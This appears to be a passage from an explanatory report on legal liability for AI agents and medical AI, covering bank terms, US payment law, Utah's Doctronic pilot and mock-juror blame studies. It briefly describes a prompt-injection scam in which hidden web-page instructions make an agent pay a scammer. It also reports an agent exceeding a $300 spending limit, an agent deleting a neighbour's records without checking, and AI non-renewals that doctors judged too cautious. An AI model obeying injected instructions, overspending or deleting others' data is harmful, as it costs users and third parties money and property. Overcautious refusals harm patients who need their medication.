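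Citi exempts agents it provides. Its broad definition of an outside agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous" action for a customer, which could cover a password manager.

Other banks made similar changes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a consultant's blog post that relies on a TechCrunch report, describes the changes at PNC and Citizens. Wells Fargo announced its change in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, and *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new section. Truist announced terms for 2027 in *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*.

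| Bank | Date | Position on outside AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | November 2026 | The agent's actions count as the customer's, even after a leak |
| PNC | 18 November 2026 | The customer is responsible for what the agent does |
| Citizens | November 2026 | The bank emailed customers a similar warning |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | The agent's instructions count as the customer's; use is "AT YOUR OWN RISK" |
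| Truist | 14 January 2027 | No agent has approval yet; the bank may treat an agent's instructions as authorised until the customer revokes access |

Much of this is older than AI agents. A general clause on passwords in Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* makes customers who share a password responsible for any payment the other person makes with it, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". Citi's *TERMS & CONDITIONS*, an earlier agreement with no section on AI, already treated any access with valid codes as authorised. The banks have now applied the old rule about sharing passwords to AI agents, and many customers will be more tempted to share a password with an agent than with a flatmate.

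### The banks' reasons

Inteligencia reports that Citi's spokesperson said the bank wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials". Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, at least until the bank has worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. It also worries that customers could be unable to trace funds an agent has moved.

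The banks' best argument is that they can see a correct password and a payment, but not what the customer told the agent. If a bank had to refund every purchase that went beyond the customer's instructions, a dishonest customer could blame the agent for a purchase they regretted, and other customers would end up paying for the refund.

The banks also have a commercial reason for these terms. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit customers but deprive banks of cheap funding. Citi's exemption for its own agents is defensible because Citi can test and control them, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a rival's, even if the rival's is safer.

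### Which transfers count as unauthorised

The main federal law on the subject is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through a set of rules called Regulation E. The Act covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit-card purchases, but mostly leaves out wire transfers. Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorised if:

- someone other than the customer initiated it;
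- that person had no actual authority to do so; and
- the customer received no benefit from it.

However, a customer who gave somebody the card, password or other means of access has no protection against that person's transfers until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, for example, the customer is fully liable if a family member or co-worker goes beyond what she allowed.

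An AI agent is not a "person" under these rules, so a court would have to decide how to treat it. The court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person to whom the customer gave access, or it could treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case the customer initiated the transfer herself. Either way, she bears the loss if the agent merely exceeds its instructions. The exception's wording is not limited to people whom customers know and can judge, though a consumer lawyer could argue that Congress was thinking of such people. Truist's terms follow this rule closely, including the customer's right to end her responsibility by telling the bank.

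A leak is different. Suppose a hacker steals the password from the agent's provider and empties the account. The customer gave access to the provider and never to the hacker, who had no authority and gave her nothing. The transfer is therefore probably unauthorised, and the Act limits her loss according to how quickly she reports it:

- up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her password was stolen;
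- up to $500 if she takes longer;
- potentially everything the hacker takes more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft, if she has still not reported it and the bank could have stopped the later ones.

The customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The commentary applies this even to someone who writes a PIN on the card.

Citi cannot change that result by contract, because the Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, addressed almost the same situation in guidance from 2021. It wrote that a bank cannot rely on a clause that removes the protections from customers who shared account information with a third party. Citi's refusal to investigate conflicts with the Act in the same way. When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer in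 time, the bank has to investigate, and if the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. Citi qualifies its sentence about an agent's errors with "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but not its sentences on leaks and investigations.

Some cases fall between an agent's mistake and a leak. A fake agent app that collects passwords is easy to classify, since the commentary treats access that a thief obtained by fraud as unauthorised. Prompt injection is much harder to classify. In this attack, a scammer hides instructions on a web page, and a genuine agent reads them and sends him money. The scammer never had the password, so the attack resembles scams that persuade a customer to make the payment herself, and the Act generally does not cover those.

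Businesses have far less protection, because the Act applies only to accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. The property manager in the invoice example would depend on state commercial law. Under that law, a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can often make a business bear the loss even when a payment is fraudulent.

### Credit cards

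The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, however late she reports it. But use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that she agreed to the use.

An Alabama appeals court applied this rule in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. Martin had written to American Express beforehand asking it not to let the charges exceed $1,000. The court held that the $50 liability limit did not apply, because Martin had handed over the card voluntarily. An AI agent with a card number and a spending limit is in much the same position as the associate.

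Credit cards also let a customer dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left her account, and the Act gives her no equivalent right over a bad purchase, although the card networks' own rules may help. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, also notes this difference.

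### California's inquiry

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the banks' new terms, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

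A term can harm customers even if no court would enforce it. A customer who reads that she "authorized" a hacker's transfers may not bother to report them, and under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act her losses can grow if she doesn't. This objection applies more strongly to Citi's clause on leaks than to its clause on an agent's errors, which largely matches federal law.

California's powers over Citi and PNC are limited because both are national banks under federal supervision. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce valid state law, but may not use the state's general supervisory powers to demand its records. California may therefore have to go to court to learn how often the banks have refused refunds.

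### Contracts that software makes

Payment law determines what the bank owes, while contract law determines whether the customer is bound to the seller. Contract law has dealt with automated buying since the 1990s. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

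The model law's drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They were thinking of software that follows fixed rules, but foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce autonomous agents and suggested that courts could read the definition to include them. So a seller does not have to worry that a sale is void because an AI made it. Without this rule, a buyer could keep the good bargains and reject the bad ones.

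The model law also lets a person cancel if she makes an error while dealing with a seller's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. The rule is meant for someone who types 100 instead of 10 and has no screen on which to notice the mistake. She must notify the seller promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The seller cannot exclude this right by contract.

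The rule fits AI agents badly. It covers an error "made by the individual", but when an agent misreads its instructions, the individual has made no error at the checkout. Most websites also display the order and ask the buyer to confirm it. An agent can click through that page, so the seller has offered a chance to correct the error but the user has never seen it. Where the rule does not apply, the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely releases a party from a contract because of her own side's error unless the other party knew or should have known about it.

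### A $300 flight that costs $1,900

Suppose a user gives an agent her card details and tells it to book a flight to Denver for under $300. The agent finds no seats at that price and buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,900, confirming the purchase on an airline checkout page that displays the price.

Her one good chance to undo this is a federal rule that requires an airline to let a passenger cancel free of charge within 24 hours of buying a ticket directly from it, if she buys at least a week before departure. The airline is exempt if it offers to hold fares for 24 hours without payment. If the agent reports the purchase promptly, she could therefore save the whole $1,900, but in this example she finds out three days later.

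**The airline** keeps the money because it has a valid contract and has supplied what the agent ordered. It had no way of knowing about the $300 limit, so neither the error rule nor the law of mistake is likely to help the customer.

**The bank** owes her nothing if she used a debit card, because she gave the agent access and it exceeded its authority. Citi's new terms would not change that. If she used a credit card, she can dispute the charge and keep her money in the meantime. But the use was probably authorised, as in Martin's case, and the airline delivered as agreed, so she will probably have to pay in the end.

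**The agent's provider** is the only party that failed to do what she asked. She could argue that it broke its contract or was negligent, but its terms may block or limit her claim, as software suppliers' terms often do. Under a cap like Anysphere's, a user on a $20 plan could recover at most $120. Her loss is $1,900 if the ticket is useless to her, or $1,600 if she takes the flight and values it at $300.

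The result is very different if someone other than the agent is at fault:

| What went wrong | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spent $1,900 instead of $300 | User bears the loss | User probably bears the loss, after a dispute |
| A hacker took the card details from the provider and spent $1,900 | Bank bears it, apart from $50 if the user reports the theft within two business days | Bank bears it, apart from $50 at most |
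| The airline never issued the ticket | User must pursue the airline, unless the card network's rules help | User can dispute the charge, and the airline will usually bear it |

Leaving the first of these losses with the user is hard to defend. The provider could have put the $300 limit into ordinary software that refuses any larger payment, regardless of the model's output. That check would take little work to add, and neither the airline nor the bank could have made it without knowing the limit. At the conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This seems right for a numerical limit. If the user had instead asked for "a reasonably priced flight", she and the provider could disagree about whether $1,900 exceeded her instructions.

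### Payment mandates

Technology firms and card networks are trying to make the user's instructions visible to everyone in the transaction. A payment mandate is a digital record of what a user authorised, which the user's device signs with a private cryptographic key. Anybody with the matching public key can then check that this key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses several kinds of mandate. If the user is present, she signs the exact basket and price before the agent pays. Otherwise, she signs instructions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline, and the agent shops within them. The bank and the card network also receive a record that an agent was involved. Visa and Mastercard have built related systems that give an agent its own payment credential, so the user does not have to give it her card number.

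A mandate would work well for the Denver flight. If the user had signed a limit of $300, the airline or the bank could have refused the $1,900 charge automatically. If they had accepted the charge anyway, she would have had a much better case. An airline that received the limit could hardly claim not to have known of the mistake. Her case against the bank is less certain, because Martin had also told American Express about his limit and still lost. But in 1978 a card company could not easily check every charge against a customer's letter, whereas a bank's computer can now compare two numbers before it approves a payment.

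A mandate is much less useful when the agent stays within the limit but chooses badly. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that leaves out checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that a signature proves what the user approved, but not that the agent understood her preferences, acted in her interest or was free of outside incentives. Such incentives will matter more if providers start to earn money from the sellers their agents recommend.

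Wagman proposes putting more into the mandate, including the user's priorities and instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That instruction would have prevented much of the damage in both examples, and a seller's computer can check it as easily as a price. A preference such as "close to the beach" is harder to check. Few people will write down every preference before a holiday, and the more a mandate leaves to the agent's judgment, the less it can help settle a dispute afterwards.

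For now, some products avoid the problem by requiring the user's approval. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and its agents ask the user to approve each purchase. If our user had read the prompt, she would have seen the $1,900 and refused. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for everything is only "a faster checkout button".

Once it does, somebody will have to decide who pays for an agent's bad judgment. Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but doubts that the companies writing the payment standards will agree on an answer, since each would prefer that another bear the loss. American card networks set a precedent in 2015, when they introduced chip cards and made whichever side had not adopted the chip, the bank or the shop, bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. They could do that because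 both sides had already signed up to their rules, whereas an agent that just types in its user's card number can operate without its provider signing anything.

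## Medical AI: warnings to patients and a developer that accepts liability

A mistake by an AI system that advises patients or renews prescriptions can cause an injury that a refund can't undo. Developers have often dealt with this risk by having the system state that it is not a doctor. Doctronic, an American company whose AI handles prescription renewals in Utah, has gone further by accepting some liability. It says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Its terms capped its liability at one dollar in 2024, but it has since rewritten them so that patients harmed by a renewal can claim up to the limits of its insurance.

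### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models included a medical disclaimer. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, covering symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025 they asked 17 language models from five companies each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it contained wording such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

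| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages combine companies with very different rates. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety, two subjects where a wrong answer could be most dangerous.

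The researchers also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 68.8% of X-rays and about 26% of the other images, which puts the average for the four 2025 models at roughly 10%, so the fall was much smaller than reported. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the latest figures describe early 2025.

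A more important limitation is that the researchers did not count advice to consult a doctor, because it does not state the model's own limits. But "ask your pharmacist before you combine these" is a better warning than "I am an AI", because it gives the patient something to do. A model that dropped the second sentence and kept the first would have scored zero. The study therefore shows that models stopped describing themselves as unqualified, but it does not show that they stopped warning patients.

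Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared, because developers do not publish how they train models to use them. One likely reason is that users find disclaimers annoying, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have guidance against needless caveats. Another is that models became more accurate. Among the image models, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models could be more accurate and give fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons.

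A generic warning becomes less useful as a model becomes more accurate. If a model attaches the same warning to every answer and one answer in five is wrong, the warning is apt a fifth of the time. If only one in a hundred is wrong, 99 of every 100 warnings are false alarms, and users have good reason to stop reading them. A patient who gets the wrong answer then has no sign that it differs from the others. The researchers want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting disclaimers to the case is sound, but putting one in every answer would make it harder for patients to notice the warnings that matter.

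### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments suggest that the wording of a warning affects how much people rely on an AI's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system opened an answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because fewer of them accepted its wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Some people still followed wrong answers even with the first-person wording.

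General caution can also harm patients, because someone who becomes suspicious of everything an AI says may ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic puzzles and estimation tasks. They answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. One group saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, and other groups saw different aids, such as highlighting of uncertain passages. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

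Repetition weakens warnings too. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people who saw privacy warnings while installing phone apps over three weeks. Compliance fell substantially, but less so when the warnings varied in appearance. Doctors have the same problem with software that flags dangerous prescriptions. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but it also gets doctors used to dismissing alerts, including important ones.

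None of these experiments followed patients making decisions about their own health. A frightened patient may read more carefully than a paid volunteer, or may be too ill to read.

### What Doctronic's system may do

Utah's arrangement with Doctronic relies mostly on limits and checks. The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and Doctronic can request one extension of up to 12 more months.

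The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. It asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and decides whether a renewal fits clinical guidelines. It must pass the case to a doctor if the case is complex or the records show a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, as can pharmacists, who see that the renewal came from an AI.

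These are routine drugs, but some can do serious harm. The approved list, which initially had 191 drugs, includes antidepressants, contraceptives, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. Continuing a blood thinner for the wrong patient can cause a dangerous bleed, and interrupting treatment can lead to a stroke.

Doctors' involvement is supposed to decrease in phases:

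| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

According to Fortune (2026), Doctronic's founders described this differently, saying doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, which could mean many more reviews, and then a random 10% of later ones. The state can amend the plan in writing, so both descriptions may have been right at different times.

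Before the interview begins, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. The contract's list of disclosures does not include a warning that the system can make mistakes.

### From one dollar to the limits of an insurance policy

Under the contract, Utah agreed not to penalise Doctronic for doing work that requires a licence, and not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. But injured patients keep every legal remedy they had before, and Doctronic must indemnify the two state agencies that signed. Utah could waive only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

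A legal remedy against the company is of limited use to a patient who has signed it away. In its March 2024 terms for its health chatbot, Doctronic called the service "frequently incorrect", excluded damages for bodily injury and "loss of life", and limited its total liability to one dollar in one clause and to the greater of one dollar or three months' payments in another. Two years later, patients using the renewal system apparently still had to accept similar terms. Telecare Aware quotes a March 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, a medical policy journal, which noted that Doctronic had bought a special malpractice policy while its terms disclaimed all responsibility for harmful outcomes.

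Doctronic has since changed the terms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updates "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic's current *Terms of Service* still offer the free chatbot "as is" and cap liability at $200 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. Neither that cap nor the chatbot's disclaimers apply to Utah renewals, where the company's liability is capped at the limit of its professional and technology insurance. Patients also no longer have to indemnify Doctronic for errors in the renewal process, unless they knowingly gave it false information or materially broke the terms.

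The difference affects how much a patient could recover. Suppose someone asks the free chatbot whether to stay on a blood thinner, gets a wrong answer and spends a week in hospital. The terms exclude any liability, and the cap would allow at most $200 to someone who had paid nothing. If the renewal system had made the same mistake, the patient could claim the cost of the hospital stay, up to the insurance limit.

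The insurance does not by itself make Doctronic liable. An insurer normally pays only if its customer owes damages, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Courts may not get to decide this soon, because Doctronic's terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless the patient opts out within 30 days.

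The size of the policy also matters, but the liability clause does not state it. A software fault can repeat the same error for everyone who takes a drug, whereas a careless doctor usually injures one patient at a time. If 40 injured patients had to share a $1 million limit, they would average $25,000 each. Doctronic's contract with Utah requires adequate financial resources but not insurance, so the state has left the amount of protection largely to the company. Even so, a policy that covers an AI's decisions is valuable to patients when some insurers are excluding AI.

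### The first results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, recorded no reports from Doctronic or the public of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined attacker might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

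Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when a doctor still had to authorise every renewal. Out of every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| The AI's recommendation | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
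| Renew | Neither found it appropriate | 2 |
| Do not renew | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Do not renew | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 9 |

According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging for a first trial, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a fall or a new medicine, the doctor might not have known. The state has started an independent review.

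These results are more informative than Doctronic's best-known figure. The company told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic attributes that number to a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan usually matched the doctor's, but its leading diagnosis did so in only 81% of cases. The study did not test renewals.

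Utah has set a stricter test for Legion, a company with a separate renewal pilot. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's contract lists agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's agreement rate on renewals, 91% at first review or 97% after a second opinion, would fall short of Legion's threshold if the state measures agreement the same way for both companies.

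### The physicians' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. The signatories argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

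The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. This answers the objection only for phase 1, and the pilot is meant to go beyond phase 1. But the board's argument is weaker than it looks if doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic says they do. The AI should be compared with that practice, and it may ask patients more questions than those doctors do.

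The American College of Physicians (2026) made a more detailed case in June, arguing that agreement with doctors does not prove safety because a test should also look for problems the system misses. It warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, and said liability for patient harm remained unresolved. The college wants independent evidence before any renewal goes out without a doctor's approval.

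Some of the criticism has had an effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the system should have access to patients' health records, and the slides for the board list better record requirements and the removal of one drug. The office and the board have also formed a joint working group. But the state is expanding the programme. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports three new pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review.

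### When a warning is enough

A useful medical warning tells the patient what is in doubt, how to settle it and when to stop relying on the AI. For an apixaban renewal, it might read: "Your bottle shows 5 mg, but pharmacy records show a newer prescription for 2.5 mg. I have not renewed either. Ask your pharmacist or prescriber today which dose is current. If you have bleeding that will not stop, call 911 and do not wait for a reply here." Patients can act on each sentence, and they are less likely to ignore a warning that appears only when the records conflict.

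Even this warning leaves the patient to make a check that the system could arrange. The patient may not remember why the dose changed, and the surgery may be closed. Doctronic's contract requires the AI to send such a case to a doctor, which is safer because a doctor can contact the prescriber and decide. The same reasoning applies whenever the person warned cannot make the check in time. Legion's system must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy. Telling a suicidal patient to verify the answer with a professional would leave the check to someone who may be in no state to make it.

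The terms of Doctronic's free chatbot forbid people to use it for chest pain or a suspected stroke, but few people with chest pain will read the terms first. The terms also say that the service may detect such cases, end the conversation and direct the user to emergency help. This is the stronger approach because the patient could see the warning during the conversation.

Refusing to renew a prescription can also harm patients. Doctors thought nearly a third of the AI's decisions not to renew were too cautious, and a patient who runs out of heart medication while waiting for a review may be worse off than one who got a routine renewal. When the AI hands over a case, someone also has to be there to take it. If Doctronic's system cannot read a label or match a name, it is meant to apologise and give the patient an email address for technical support, which is little help to someone who has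 almost run out of tablets.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. It has a commercial reason to do so, since each case it hands over takes up a doctor's time. A wrong approval would have cost it almost nothing in damages under the one-dollar cap, but with the current terms, the company and its insurer could lose money if it tunes the system to approve too many renewals.

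## Experiments on shared blame: mock jurors and teams of agents

When American jurors divide fault by percentages, as they did in the Tesla case, they cannot assign any of it to an AI system. A juror who thinks the software was partly to blame has to give that share to somebody else, and a real verdict doesn't show who received it. Two experiments published in November 2026 examine shared responsibility. In one, mock jurors blamed an AI system and then had to reassign the blame. In the other, teams of AI agents often let through more harm than a single agent doing the same work.

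### Four cases with a line for the AI

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in an online experiment. The participants first learned a simplified legal test. Under this test, a party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, in which the victim always lost $100,000:

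- A fan clones an influencer's voice, once with an AI tool and otherwise with older software, and posts the recordings. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom for a kidnapping that never happened.
- A man with a kidney condition follows a friend's AI-written diet and the friend's own advice to fast. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains the system on the upload, other users extract long passages, and the author loses his book deal.
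- A restaurant owner asks an agent to fix his slow website. To free up space, the agent deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that developed and deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. After being told that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned rules for turning fault into damages and gave a last set of percentages while an on-screen calculator converted them into dollars.

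Among participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI less often when it had not clearly caused the harm. They assigned it fault in 16% of judgments on the kidnapping and 10% of those on the diet, compared with about 40% on the leaked novel and 37% on the deleted records. One participant gave the agent that deleted the records 65% because it acted "without checking with anyone first". Another also blamed the agent, but added that it could delete files only because its deployer allowed it to. Participants who thought that AI systems can plan or feel pain assigned hardly more fault to them, so seeing software as a person explains little of the blame.

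### Where the AI's share went

Three participants initially divided fault for the leaked novel the same way: 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who uploaded it and 15% to the AI. When blaming the AI was no longer an option, one moved the AI's 15% to the deployer, for a total of 55%. Another wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and gave 12% to the author, 47% to the deployer and 41% to the editor. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

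Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI to the victim or the user. How often this happened depends on where one thinks the AI's share should have gone. If all of it should have gone to the deployer, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had blamed the AI.

But some people may simply have scaled up the remaining shares. Without the AI's 15 points, the other three shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives about 12, 47 and 41. The participant who chose those numbers had not changed her or his view of how the author, the deployer and the editor compared. If only a change in those relative shares counts, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (This count leaves out two judgments that had put all the fault on the AI, because they left nothing to scale up.)

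The 73% figure assumes that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's own 45%. Scaling up treats the AI like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts usually spread among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The employee comparison seems closer, because the deployer built the system and decided what it could do. But the user also chose to rely on it, and the restaurant owner gave the agent a password to a server that held someone else's data. It is therefore not obvious that the deployer should always absorb the AI's whole share, so 27% is the safer figure.

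Even that figure may be slightly too high, because the study had no comparison group that answered twice without being told that an AI cannot bear fault. Some of the changes could therefore be second thoughts, although participants saw their earlier answers, which should have limited accidental changes. Leakage occurred in 18% of all judgments by the broader measure and 7% by the narrower one, much lower rates than among the judgments that blamed the AI.

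### What leakage costs a victim

The table shows how much of his $100,000 loss the author would recover based on the three participants' answers, depending on whether the editor can pay and which rule applies.

| Final fault: author, deployer, editor | Both defendants can pay | Editor bankrupt, several liability | Editor bankrupt, joint and several liability from 51% fault | Editor bankrupt, full joint and several liability |
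|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If both defendants can pay, scaling up the shares costs the author only $2,000. If the editor is bankrupt and the 51% threshold applies, it costs the author $43,000, because the deployer's share drops from 55% to 47%, below the threshold, and the deployer no longer has to cover the editor's share. Under contributory negligence, the author would collect nothing in any of the three cases, because each participant assigned him some fault.

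Nguyen and colleagues call such thresholds "liability cliffs", because one percentage point can change the award abruptly. Besides contributory negligence and the two forms of joint and several liability in the table, they tested a rule that denies compensation to victims with 50% or more of the fault. Jurors who know about a cliff might adjust their findings to get the victim paid. Real trials provide some evidence of this. Best and Donohue found in 2012 that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar any compensation. However, they compared states, which may differ in other ways.

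Two-thirds of the participants were assigned to learn a rule with a cliff, and the rest learned only rules without one. None of the four cliffs had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they increased the share of final answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a cliff after the participant learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who didn't learn about one.

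The participants who crossed the threshold and explained why did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share for the leaked novel from 10% to 51% because the company might have promised to keep the manuscript safe, though nothing in the case suggested that it had. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to change the award from nothing to $51,000, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

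The test was weak for two of the rules. Under contributory negligence, the researchers expected sympathetic jurors to reduce the victim's share to zero if it was between 1% and 20%, but only 14 of 58 judgments had put it in that range. Under full joint and several liability, raising an innocent deployer's share to 1% helps the victim only if the user cannot pay. The researchers did not reveal whether the user could pay, because courts usually keep that from jurors.

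### A proposed exception for careless users of AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and accidentally cause a single harm. Under that rule, if the third participant's division were a real verdict and the editor were bankrupt, the author would collect $75,000 instead of $30,000. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability in negligence cases, but they already make a similar exception for harm from hazardous substances. Colorado's new law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to their shares.

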